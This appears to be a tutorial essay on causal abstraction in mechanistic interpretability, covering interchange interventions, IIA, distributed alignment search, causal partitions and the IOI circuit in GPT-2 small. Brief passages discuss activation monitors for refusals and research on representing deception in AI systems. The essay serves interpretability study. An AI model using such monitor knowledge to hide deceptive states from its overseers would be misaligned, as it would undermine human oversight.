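# Choosing how detailed a causal model of a neural network should be

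## Causal models of a network, and what makes one coarser than another

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Anyone with a network's weights can record every number the network computes, change any of those numbers, and run the network again. To get a shorter account that a person can follow, researchers propose a small causal model, often a short algorithm with a few named variables, and check whether intervening on the network has the effects the model predicts.

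A neural network has many true descriptions, which differ in how much detail they include. One is the complete list of weights and activations, and another is a table of which input leads to which output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, draw a comparison with cognitive scientists, who can study a mind as biochemistry or as observable behaviour but often find a level in between more illuminating. There are many levels in between, so researchers have to choose how much detail the model should have, called its grain. A good match with the network is not enough to determine that choice, because models of quite different grain can match the same network perfectly.

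### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables. Variables that depend on nothing else are inputs, variables on which nothing else depends are outputs, and the rest are intermediate variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the other variables from them. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its mechanism with a chosen value and runs the rest of the model as before. Only variables downstream of the intervention can change as a result.

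A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and activation functions that produce them. This is the low-level model. The high-level model is a simpler one that somebody proposes to explain the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents a small high-level model of a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The model is a circuit with seven variables. Four binary inputs, A1 to A4, represent the objects. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise. When all four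 inputs are 0, B1, B2 and C are all 1. If B1 is then set to 0 without changing the inputs, C becomes 0.

### When one model abstracts another

Comparing such a circuit with a network requires an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable a group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for computing the high-level variable's value from the group's activations. The comparison ignores low-level variables outside every group. Together, the rules define a translation, written τ, from states of the network to states of the high-level model. A second translation, ω, maps interventions on the network to interventions on the high-level model, so fixing a whole group of activations counts as fixing the variable that the group represents.

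The central condition is one equation. For a low-level model L, a high-level model H, and every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ( Run( L under i ) ) = Run( H under ω(i) ).

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and translating the output. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, applying it to the high-level model, and running that model. When the two are equal, H is an exact transformation of L, a notion that Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017.

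The condition is too permissive by itself. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that it treats a "far too broad" range of differences as inessential, and they trace the problem to two sources, one of which is probability. Rubenstein and colleagues worked with models whose inputs follow a probability distribution, and a suitably chosen distribution can hide almost any difference between two models. If two unrelated models allow no interventions and each receives one particular input with certainty, only one state of each model ever occurs. A translation that sends every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other then satisfies the condition, in both directions.

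The other source is that the original definition leaves ω as a free choice, separate from τ. Beckers and Halpern describe two models that share the binary variables X1 and X2. In the copying model, X2 takes its value from X1, and in the independent model, neither variable affects the other. Suppose we may intervene on the copying model only by setting X1, and on the independent model only by setting both variables to the same value. An ω that pairs these interventions makes each model an exact transformation of the other, although only the copying model has a causal arrow from X1 to X2.

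In another of their examples, they add a switch to a model. When the switch is on, everything works as before, and when it is off, every other variable behaves arbitrarily. The model with the switch still counts as a transformation of the original, because no state of the original translates to one with the switch off. The supposed abstraction is therefore more detailed than the model it abstracts.

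Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ, requiring that τ reach every high-level state, and no longer relying on a choice of distribution. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires τ to come from a grouping of the kind described above, with a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and interpretability researchers adopted it but relaxed one requirement. In the original definition, the reading rules must give a value for every possible state of a group. Geiger and colleagues allow rules that leave some states without a value, and the same-or-different network needs such rules.

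### A network that compares two pairs

The network in the example has thirteen variables: four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output Y. Every unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer applies ReLU to X1 − X2, X2 − X1, X3 − X4 and X4 − X3. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the first two units in this layer are both 0 when X1 = X2, and exactly one of them is 1 otherwise.

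Write p for the sum of the first two units and q for the sum of the other two. So p is 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and q does the same job for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds p − q, q − p, p and q, again cut off at 0. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

Y = ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) ).

Y is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ. Reading "Y is at most 0" as yes gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

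The minus signs are necessary, although a reader may find +0.99 in the paper's output weights. With a plus sign, the network gets the input 1,0,1,0 wrong. Neither pair matches, so the answer should be yes, but Y is 1.98, which means no. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a larger version of the same network, and their formula subtracts the corresponding terms.

In the alignment, each A corresponds to an X, and C corresponds to Y. B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer and has the value 1 if those units are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two units and follows the same rule. Nothing corresponds to the second hidden layer.

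The standard way to test an alignment is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but sets some part of it to the value it has on a different input, the source. For example, if the base is 0,0,0,0 and the source is 1,0,0,0, an intervention on B1 runs the network on 0,0,0,0 but gives the two units that stand for B1 the values they have on 1,0,0,0.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Y | Answer |
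|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0,0 | 0 | yes |
| Source 1,0,0,0 | 1,0,0,0 | 1,0,1,0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with the source's first two hidden units | 1,0,0,0 | 1,0,1,0 | 0.01 | no |

In the circuit, B1 is 0 on the source input. Setting B1 to 0 in the base run, where B2 is 1, makes C 0, so the circuit's output is "no", the same as the network's.

That was an easy swap, since from the first hidden layer onward the altered run is identical to the source run. A harder one keeps the source and takes 0,0,1,0 as the base. In both inputs exactly one pair matches, so the network outputs no to each. After the swap the first hidden layer holds 1,0,1,0, p and q are both 1, Y falls to 0, and the answer is yes. The circuit gives the same result: B1 is 0 from the source, B2 is 0 from the base, they are equal, C is 1. Neither input yields a yes by itself, so this agreement is much better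 evidence that the network keeps the two comparisons apart. (It is also a swap that the +0.99 version would fail.)

The abstraction holds only if the reading rule for B1 assigns no value to the state in which both of B1's units are 1. Under "equal means same", that state would count as a match. But p would be 2, and with a matching second pair Y would be 0.02, which means no, whereas the circuit predicts yes. No input produces this state, because X1 − X2 and X2 − X1 cannot both be positive. Geiger and colleagues openly accept the restriction. Constructive abstraction, as they use the term, concerns interventions that stay within what the network does on its inputs.

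### Scoring an imperfect match

Networks trained on real tasks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA over every ordered pair of base and source inputs, but they use a random sample of pairs for large networks.

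Their illustration is a network with two hidden units that computes "and". The first unit holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the other holds 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs true if the two units add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four input combinations. In the high-level model, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is true if both are true. Each of the sixteen ordered pairs of input combinations gives one swap for V1 and one for V2. The network and the model give the same output on 26 of these 32 swaps, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent.

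The failures are easy to find by hand. When both inputs are true, the units hold 0.5 and 0.55, which sum to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. Each value includes 0.05 from the input that its unit is not supposed to represent. If the first unit's value instead comes from a run on (true, false) and the second's from a run on (false, true), both of those contributions vanish. The sum is then 0.95 and the network outputs false, where the high-level model outputs true. If only one contribution vanishes, the sum is exactly 1, which still counts as false. This gives three failures for V1 and, by the same arithmetic, three for V2.

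A score of 81 per cent is also only slightly better than the 75 per cent a network would get by always outputting false. Only eight of the 32 swaps should give true, and the network gets six of those eight wrong. The fault was at least easy to fix. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the network on a single swap, for one update, IIA rose to 100 per cent and the network's ordinary behaviour did not change.

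IIA compares outputs, whereas the equation for exact transformation covers every high-level variable. Researchers can also compute IIA separately for each variable, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) does. In that case, only a perfect score for every variable indicates that all interventions have the same effect in both models.

### Alignment maps and the search for them

In the examples so far, each high-level variable had its own units, but this is seldom true of trained networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the difficulty with another two-unit "and" network, whose hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. The network outputs true if the units sum to more than 1.8, and it is right on all four inputs. If we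 run it on the base input 0,1 but take the first unit's value from the source input 1,1, the units hold about 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum is too low, so the output is false when it should be true. If we instead rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before the swap, its two coordinates are the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives units of about 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is true. The high-level model was therefore right, and the first test failed because it swapped a single unit, which did not correspond to a single input.

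An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, as the rotation did here, before anyone assigns parts of them to variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) writes it as z = A(h), where h is the layer's activation vector and z splits into subspaces, one for each high-level variable and one more for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Because A is invertible, h can be recovered exactly from z.

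The map need not be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same-or-different task, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. D1 affects nothing. Yet if we rename D1 as B1 and define B2 as "D1 and D2 are equal", which is a reversible relabelling, we get the original circuit with its two comparisons. Some limit on the map seems necessary, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that without one the method becomes vacuous.

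Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the usual way to find a rotation. The researcher freezes both models, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions each high-level variable gets. For each pair of base and source inputs, the procedure rotates the layer's activations from both runs, replaces the chosen dimensions of the base run with those of the source run, rotates the result back, and runs the remaining layers. The high-level model provides the target output. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the target across many pairs of inputs.

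Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that they had trained on the same-or-different task, with 16 units in each layer. For the model with two equality variables, DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 1.00 on the pairs it had trained on. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 0.60, and chance is 0.50. The IIA for DAS was 0.88 with the smallest number of dimensions and 1.00 with the largest. Plain DAS requires a search over this number by hand, but Boundless DAS, the method of *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation.

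### Four ways of being coarser

"Coarser" can mean four different things here, two of which concern the model's own parts. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values that each group can take. The same-or-different circuit, for example, comes from dropping the four units of its network's second hidden layer, merging the four units of the first into two pairs, and reducing each pair's activations to "same" or "different". These steps cut the number of variables from thirteen to seven.

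A model can also be made coarser by reducing its number of variables. If B2 is removed from the seven-variable model, C depends on B1 and directly on A3 and A4. The resulting six-variable model is still a constructive abstraction of the network and correctly predicts the result of every swap of B1, but it makes no prediction about what happens inside the second comparison. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS with a model that has only the first pair's equality. On the trained network with 16 units per layer, its IIA reached 0.90 at best, against 1.00 for the model with both equalities. On a network with 32 units per layer, both models peaked at 0.99, so the best score does not distinguish them there. Removing both B1 and B2 leaves only the link from inputs to output, which is the trivial model. Merging variables loses less information than dropping them. If B1 and B2 become one variable with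 four values, the model keeps all of their information but no longer states that one comparison can change while the other stays fixed.

A model can be coarser by having fewer values per variable. On real inputs the two units behind B1 take three joint states: 0,0 for a matching pair, 1,0 when the first object has the larger value, and 0,1 when the second does. A finer circuit could give B1 three values, and it would pass every swap that the two-valued circuit passes, because the extra distinction exists in the network but has no effect on the answer. Other mergers make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose B1 merges 0,0 with 1,0 as "the first object is not smaller". In the swap from the table, base and source then have the same value of B1, so the model predicts that the answer stays yes, but the network outputs no. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the general point with a sum, arguing that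 one should not replace three variables by their total if settings with the same total lead to different outcomes.

A model can be coarser than the full circuit because it covers fewer inputs. In eight of the sixteen inputs the second pair matches, so the right answer is whether the first pair matches. A model in which C copies B1 is exact for every swap among those eight inputs, but it is wrong on all of the other eight. A researcher could use this model to explain the network's answers on the first eight and give only a table of outputs for the rest.

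Finally, someone can tolerate more error. If the same model, in which C copies B1, is applied to all sixteen inputs and they are equally common, it predicts only half of the outputs correctly, which is useless. But if the second pair matches in nine out of ten inputs, the model correctly predicts 90 per cent of outputs and 90 per cent of swaps of B1. Someone who tolerates one error in ten can then use it everywhere. Unlike a model restricted to fewer inputs, this one doesn't specify where the exceptions are, and includes them only in an average error rate.

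How much disappears depends on how one takes the average. The definition of approximate abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* leaves three things open: a measure of distance between the predicted and actual states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the distances into one number. IIA scores each output as right or wrong and takes the mean. In 2019 Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed taking the worst case instead, which means that a model that is right nine times in ten fails.

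Dropping variables or merging values changes the model itself, while covering fewer inputs or tolerating more error can change only what someone claims about it. These four changes do not form a single scale from coarse to fine. For example, a circuit with a three-valued B1 and no B2 has fewer variables than the original circuit but makes a distinction that the original does not, so neither is coarser overall.

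## Deciding what the model has to explain

Causal models with quite different levels of detail can match the same network, so the choice between them depends on what researchers want to know. They have to decide that fairly precisely before they can choose a level of detail.

A researcher who wants to explain why a chat model sometimes refuses requests has to say which behaviour they mean. All refusals count as one outcome if the behaviour is whether the model refuses, but as thousands if it is how the refusal is worded. The researcher also has to decide which inputs to cover. In the same-or-different task, a causal model that covers only inputs whose second pair matches can leave out the comparison of that pair.

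The contrast is easier to overlook. "Why did it refuse?" may mean "why did it refuse instead of complying?", and a single variable for whether the request looks harmful might be enough to answer that. But it may also mean "why did it refuse outright instead of helping with the harmless half?" The same variable doesn't explain this, because the request looks harmful either way. The explanation has to include how the network handles the parts of a request.

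What the model has to explain also depends on how it will be used. Someone who wants to predict refusals needs only the distinctions that change the prediction, though whether the predictions hold on new inputs is a separate test. Someone who wants to edit the network needs to know where to intervene and what else would change. A monitor, which is a program that reads activations and raises an alarm, needs the distinctions that determine whether to raise it. A researcher comparing two networks needs variables that both have, which usually rules out anything as fine as individual units.

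### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme for sorting such questions in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains it with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is addition. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum reaches ten, or it might work in binary. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out the steps, and these could be gears or silicon.

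He and colleagues then apply the levels to deception by an AI system. The computational questions include what counts as lying and what in the system's input and internal state determines whether it lies. The algorithmic questions are how the system represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an output. The implementation questions are which layers, units or attention heads do this, and whether the representations are in one place or spread out. In their view, most interpretability research had concentrated on implementation, and they advise every study to state its level.

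*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) proposes Marr's scheme as a standard for explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque systems understandable. The main reason is that different people need to know different things about the same system, and Marr's scheme already consists of different questions. For example, someone whose loan application a system has turned down will want to know what in the application counted against them, which is a question about the system's inputs and outputs. An engineer who has to repair the same system needs to know which part to change.

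Marr's levels settle part of the choice of grain. The trivial model, which goes straight from input to output, is a good answer to a computational question but doesn't answer an algorithmic one. However, the seven-variable circuit, the six-variable circuit without B2 and the circuit with a three-valued B1 are all algorithmic. So are two accounts of the cash register that both mention carrying, even if only one lists where the machine keeps the carried digit. Most of the choice of grain is between models at this middle level, and Marr's scheme gives no guidance there.

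### Starting from the behaviour

Philosophers of science who write about mechanisms usually count levels differently. They hold that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one account, while another account explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. There can be any number of these levels, and none is uniquely mechanistic.

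Williams and colleagues object to the idea that a network has one true division into parts. They argue that different divisions suit different aims, such as controlling outputs, understanding how a network generalises or detecting deception. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into a list of features. The length of the list depends on the experimenter's settings, and one feature may split into several when the settings change. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no correct list to find, although researchers often treat this variation as a defect of the tool.

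Williams and colleagues also argue that a careful description of the behaviour should guide how the network is divided. The search for a mechanism normally begins by working out what there is to explain, and behaviour continues to limit the candidates after that. Interpretability researchers tend to contrast their work with purely behavioural study, with good reason, because many algorithms can produce the same outputs. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which differ between algorithms even where the ordinary outputs agree. If a network that adds numbers makes most of its mistakes on sums with several carries, that is a reason to try a model with a variable for the carry. If the mistakes are unrelated to carrying, that model may divide the network in the wrong place. Behaviour can show which distinctions are worth testing, but the carry variable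 still has to pass intervention tests.

### The coarsest grouping that loses nothing

For one part of the problem, the number of values a variable should have, there is an exact answer. It comes from Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. Let I be something that one can set, such as an image or the activations of a layer, and let T be the chosen output. Two states i and j belong to the same class exactly when

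P( T | set I to i ) = P( T | set I to j ).

The resulting classes form the causal partition of I with respect to T. Because this definition depends on T, a layer has a causal partition only with respect to a particular choice of T.

In their main example, I is a black-and-white image and T is a behaviour that the image may trigger. A horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour but predicts it just as well, because a hidden factor produces both. We need four classes to sort images by what they predict, one for each combination of bars, but only two to sort them by what happens when we draw the bars in ourselves. The same thing can happen in a network when an early activation feeds both the layer under study and, by another route, the output. A pattern in that layer can then correlate with refusals without causing any.

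Chalupka and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, the causal partition can merge predictive classes but not split them. A researcher can therefore sort states by prediction and then test one state from each class, which helps when a layer has too many states to set one by one.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, group the outputs as well as the inputs, and prove that the result is the coarsest description from which one can recover every effect without loss. Anything coarser loses causal information or makes some interventions ambiguous, and anything finer adds no causal information. Philosophers call a similar requirement proportionality. The paper illustrates the result with a simulated population of 100 neurons. An image with a horizontal bar produces a pulse of activity, and an image with a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm, each with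 probability 0.8. The full partition has four classes of image. Someone who asks only about the pulse needs only two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Sorting by the vertical bar would not work, because the chance of a pulse after showing a vertical bar is 0 or 0.8, depending on whether the image also has a horizontal bar.

The definition gives B1 its two values if T is the answer to each input. For any given second pair, the two states of B1's units that indicate a mismatch lead to the same answer, and the one that indicates a match leads to the opposite answer, so there are two classes, "same" and "different". If T is instead the overall rate of yes answers when all sixteen inputs are equally common, each of the three states gives a yes exactly half the time, because half of all second pairs match. All three states then fall into one class, and B1 disappears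 from the model. Whoever chooses T therefore has to decide whether it is an average or an answer to each input.

The whole circuit can also disappear from the model. If I is the complete input and T is the answer, the partition has two classes of eight inputs each, one for yes and one for no. This is the trivial model again, and for this question it is the coarsest lossless one. B1 and B2 enter the model only when the question is about interventions inside the network.

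Exact equality is a demanding standard. Chalupka and colleagues point out that almost all systems have no exact description coarser than the basic partition, and that even the basic partition may be barely coarser than the raw states. A network's output probabilities are real numbers, so two different activation vectors will seldom give exactly the same probabilities.

### Grouping for a decision

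Suppose that setting one layer of a chat model to each of four hidden states makes the model refuse with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The four probabilities differ, so the exact partition has four classes. But if the causal model is for a monitor that raises an alarm when a refusal is more likely than not, two classes are enough, because the monitor raises an alarm in the first two states and not in the last two.

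In the table, states with the same letter in a column belong to the same class.

| Hidden state | Chance of refusal | Exact refusal rate | Alarm for refusal above 0.5 | Chance of formal tone | Separate alarms for refusal and formal tone, both above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.9 | a | a | 0.7 | a |
| s2 | 0.8 | b | a | 0.3 | b |
| s3 | 0.2 | c | b | 0.7 | c |
| s4 | 0.1 | d | b | 0.3 | d |

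If the states are equally common, the two merged classes have refusal rates of 0.85 and 0.15. Using these to predict the rate in a particular state gives an error of 0.05, which makes no difference to the alarm. The coarser question also takes fewer runs to answer. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 runs in each state to tell a rate of 0.9 from 0.8, but only about 20 to tell that 0.8 is above 0.5.

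With the threshold at 0.85 there are still two classes, but one now contains only s1 and the other contains s2, s3 and s4. Someone who runs both monitors needs three classes.

Adding tone as a second output changes the partition again. For tone alone, s1 belongs with s3 and s2 with s4, but neither pair is grouped together for refusals. A monitor for both outputs therefore needs all four states, while the monitor for refusals needed two. Chalupka and colleagues combine partitions this way, taking the coarsest one that keeps every boundary in each. Even that partition may be too coarse for exact work, because two states can have the same refusal rate and the same rate of formal answers but differ in how often an answer is both.

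Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, turn the idea of grouping for a decision into a general rule. They object that the causal partition separates some states for no practical reason. In their example, a person can smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke, and the outcome is the age at death. The chance of dying before 50 is 0.026 for Marlboro, 0.024 for other brands and 0.001 for non-smokers. Because the chances for the two groups of smokers differ slightly, the causal partition treats the brands as separate causes. It also merges death before 50 with death after 90, since in this example the two are equally likely whatever the person smokes. Hardly anyone would want to treat those as one outcome.

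Their rule adds a table of how much the person values each combination of habit and age at death. It merges two causes if both give the highest expected value, or if neither does. Not smoking has the highest expected value, at about 1,947, compared with about 1,772 for Marlboro and about 1,729 for other brands, so the last two merge into "smoking". Two outcomes merge only if the person values them equally under every habit, so early and late death stay separate.

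The monitor's problem is slightly different, because Kinney and Watson's agent chooses the cause, whereas a monitor has to react to whatever state the network is in. If an editor can set the layer to any of the four hidden states and wants as many refusals as possible, their rule puts s1 in one class and the other three states in another. If the editor wants as few refusals as possible, the rule puts s4 in a class of its own. Editing therefore needs a different model from monitoring at 0.5, even though the probabilities are the same.

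The rule also discards a lot of useful information. If the editor turns out to be unable to produce s1, the two-class model doesn't show that s2 is nearly as good and s4 is hopeless. Kinney and Watson's rule can also separate states that the causal partition merges, so its result isn't always coarser. This can happen when two states have identical effects on refusals but one is harder to bring about.

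### Choosing groups of variables

A researcher also has to decide which low-level variables to put together in the first place. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give five conditions for this:

1. Relations that are not causal, such as those between neighbouring pixels, should disappear inside the groups.
2. The groups must not form a loop, in which one group influences another that influences it back.
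3. It must be possible to put every question of interest in terms of whole groups. If a study asks what a drug does to recovery, recovery cannot share a variable with blood pressure.
4. The available data must still be enough to answer the questions after the grouping.
5. Among the groupings that pass, the coarser is better.

Their algorithm starts with the finest grouping that satisfies the first two conditions. It then merges groups and drops variables that appear in no question, as long as the conditions still hold. It can end with different groupings, because several may meet the conditions without any being coarser than the others.

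Xia and Bareinboim's worked example has thirteen variables: a person's age, gender and testosterone level, two moustache hairs, four atoms of another hair, and four pixels of a photograph. The questions are how the photograph would change if one set the moustache, the moustache and gender together, or age. They merge the atoms into a third hair and the pixels into one image, then merge the three hairs into one moustache, because no question treats the hairs separately. Merging age, gender and moustache would go too far, because the effect of age could no longer be distinguished from the effect of the moustache. The five variables they stop at include testosterone, although no question mentions it. Their algorithm would drop it if the remaining data were still enough to answer the questions.

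For neural networks, the conditions about non-causal relations and limited data matter less than elsewhere, because every activation has a known mechanism and researchers can run any intervention. The choice of variables therefore depends mostly on the third condition. If researchers only ask what happens when the first comparison in the same-or-different network changes, they can leave out B2. If they always ask about changing both comparisons at once, a single variable with four values is enough. They need both B1 and B2 only if they want to change each comparison separately.

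After choosing the variables, a researcher also has to group their values, and the obvious grouping can be a bad one. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim describe a simplified model of heart disease with two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, each either high or low. The risk is 0.9 when only LDL is high and 0.1 in the other three cases. Total cholesterol is the same whether only LDL or only HDL is high, so no model that uses the total can get both risks right. They suggest using LDL minus HDL instead, which works but has three values. The causal partition for heart disease would have only two, one for "only LDL is high" and one for everything else. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) also deals with the information lost by merging too many values.

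Xia and Bareinboim's general test for merging two values is stricter than the causal partition. The values must have the same effect on everything downstream under all background conditions, so the test would keep B1 even when its effect does not show in the average rate of yes answers. Without further knowledge of the mechanisms, however, the only grouping certain to pass is the one that merges nothing. They therefore offer a weaker version, which accepts a merge if it leaves the answers to a given list of questions unchanged, but they suspect that a test that does not depend on the questions would be more useful. A researcher who uses the weaker version has to recheck the merges whenever somebody adds a question.

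### Whether this makes explanation arbitrary

If the right level of detail depends on the question, an explanation may seem to reveal more about the researcher than about the network. Kinney and Watson raise the objection that their own method merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They answer that scientific discovery always serves some goal. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a critic could accept it and conclude that all of science is arbitrary in the same way.

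A model's purpose determines which question it should answer, but whether its answer is correct depends on the network. Given a threshold of 0.5, a model that puts s2 and s3 in one class is wrong, whoever proposes it, because only one of those states leads to an alarm. Likewise, the vertical bar does not cause the pulse, whatever the modeler's interests are. Chalupka and colleagues make a similar point: macro-level causes "cannot be defined arbitrarily", and whether a system has any is an empirical question.

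Kinney and Watson's reanalysis of climate data supports this answer better than their argument does. The data cover wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific over 13,140 weeks. Chalupka and colleagues had found four wind patterns with different effects on temperature. Kinney and Watson added an agent with a strong preference for water near 26 °C, and only one pattern still stood out, the westerly wind that brings on El Niño. The preference concerned only temperature, so they had to find out from the data that such an agent should watch for this wind.

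The objection still has some force when researchers can adjust the purpose. A researcher who has already fitted a two-class model can look for a threshold at which two classes suffice, and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works for the four refusal probabilities. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the outputs, inputs and threshold before comparing models. This is harder in safety work, where people often want a model of the network for problems they cannot yet describe. Someone who builds a monitor for refusals and later wants to detect deception may find that they merged states they now need to tell apart. If further uses are likely, it makes sense to keep a record of the finer states, even when the model in daily use has only two.

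## Drawing up candidate models at several levels of detail

Once the question has narrowed the range of models, researchers draw up candidates in two ways. Some guess an algorithm that would solve the task and then look for its variables in the network. Others break the network's activations into features and group these until the model is small enough to read. Either method can produce models of the same behaviour at very different levels of detail.

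### One task at four grains

Indirect object identification means choosing the right name to end a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the network scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and the researchers judged most interventions by how much this gap changed.

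The coarsest model of interest has a single intermediate variable, name order, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The model outputs the name in the other position. It gives the same answers as the trivial model, but it also predicts that the network has an internal state that carries name order. If we copy that state from a sentence about Alice and Tom in which the repeated name comes first, the network should end our sentence with "John".

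Wang and colleagues found something close to this state. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Four of these heads pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, and later heads copy less information from that position as a result. This "position signal" is the nearest thing in the network to the name-order variable. A good fit for that variable proves little without further restrictions, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports near-perfect IIA on this task even for untrained networks.

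A finer model is the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

This model has a variable for which name is repeated, so the name's identity matters as well as its position. If we copy the relevant state from a sentence that repeats a different name in the same position, the name-order model predicts no change. But in the four heads that pass on the position signal, the name's identity also has an effect, though a smaller one than its position. In the earlier heads that detect the repetition, changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of intervening on the four later heads. The name-order model is therefore nearly sufficient for the earlier heads but incomplete for the later ones.

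The two models also differ on sentences outside the templates. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away, so that both names occurred twice. This leaves the name order unchanged, but step 2 now removes both names. The network ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of these passages, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. So repeating Mary's name raises the error rate, which the name-order model cannot explain. The three-step algorithm is not quite right either, because it gives no answer for these passages, while the network still ranked Mary higher in about three-quarters of them.

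The next model divides the work among seven classes of heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name. Induction Heads also detect it, but rely on Previous Token Heads to do so. S-Inhibition Heads (the four above) pass the result to Name Mover Heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the names they attend to, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if the Name Mover Heads fail.

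The three-step algorithm leaves out the network's backup components and the components that work against the right answer. It therefore predicts that the network will fail if a researcher disables the components that carry out step 3. Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular Name Movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap between the two scores fell by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over.

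The finest of the four models lists 26 individual heads and distinguishes between heads that the seven classes treat as interchangeable. For example, only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the regular Name Movers. Two others copy both names equally, one mostly copies the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. A model with one variable for "backup" cannot predict what happens if we knock out only the last of these. Each of the 26 heads made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original gap once suitable other heads were removed. This is some reason to list them all, though not a strong one for the heads with the smallest effects.

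A comparison from the same study shows how easily one could choose the wrong level of detail. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. On ordinary sentences, its score gap was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit is the better model by that measure. But when they knocked out whole classes of heads, the full network did much better than the smaller circuit, which has no backup heads to compensate.

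### Price tagging with Alpaca

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by tracing effects backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead began by proposing four causal models for one task, then tested them all on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca is now only of historical interest, but the experiment is still a good example of testing rival causal models with the same method.

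Alpaca is prompted to answer yes if a price lies between two bounds and no otherwise. The price and both bounds are between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The bounds are always 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. Within that range, 85 per cent of its answers were right.

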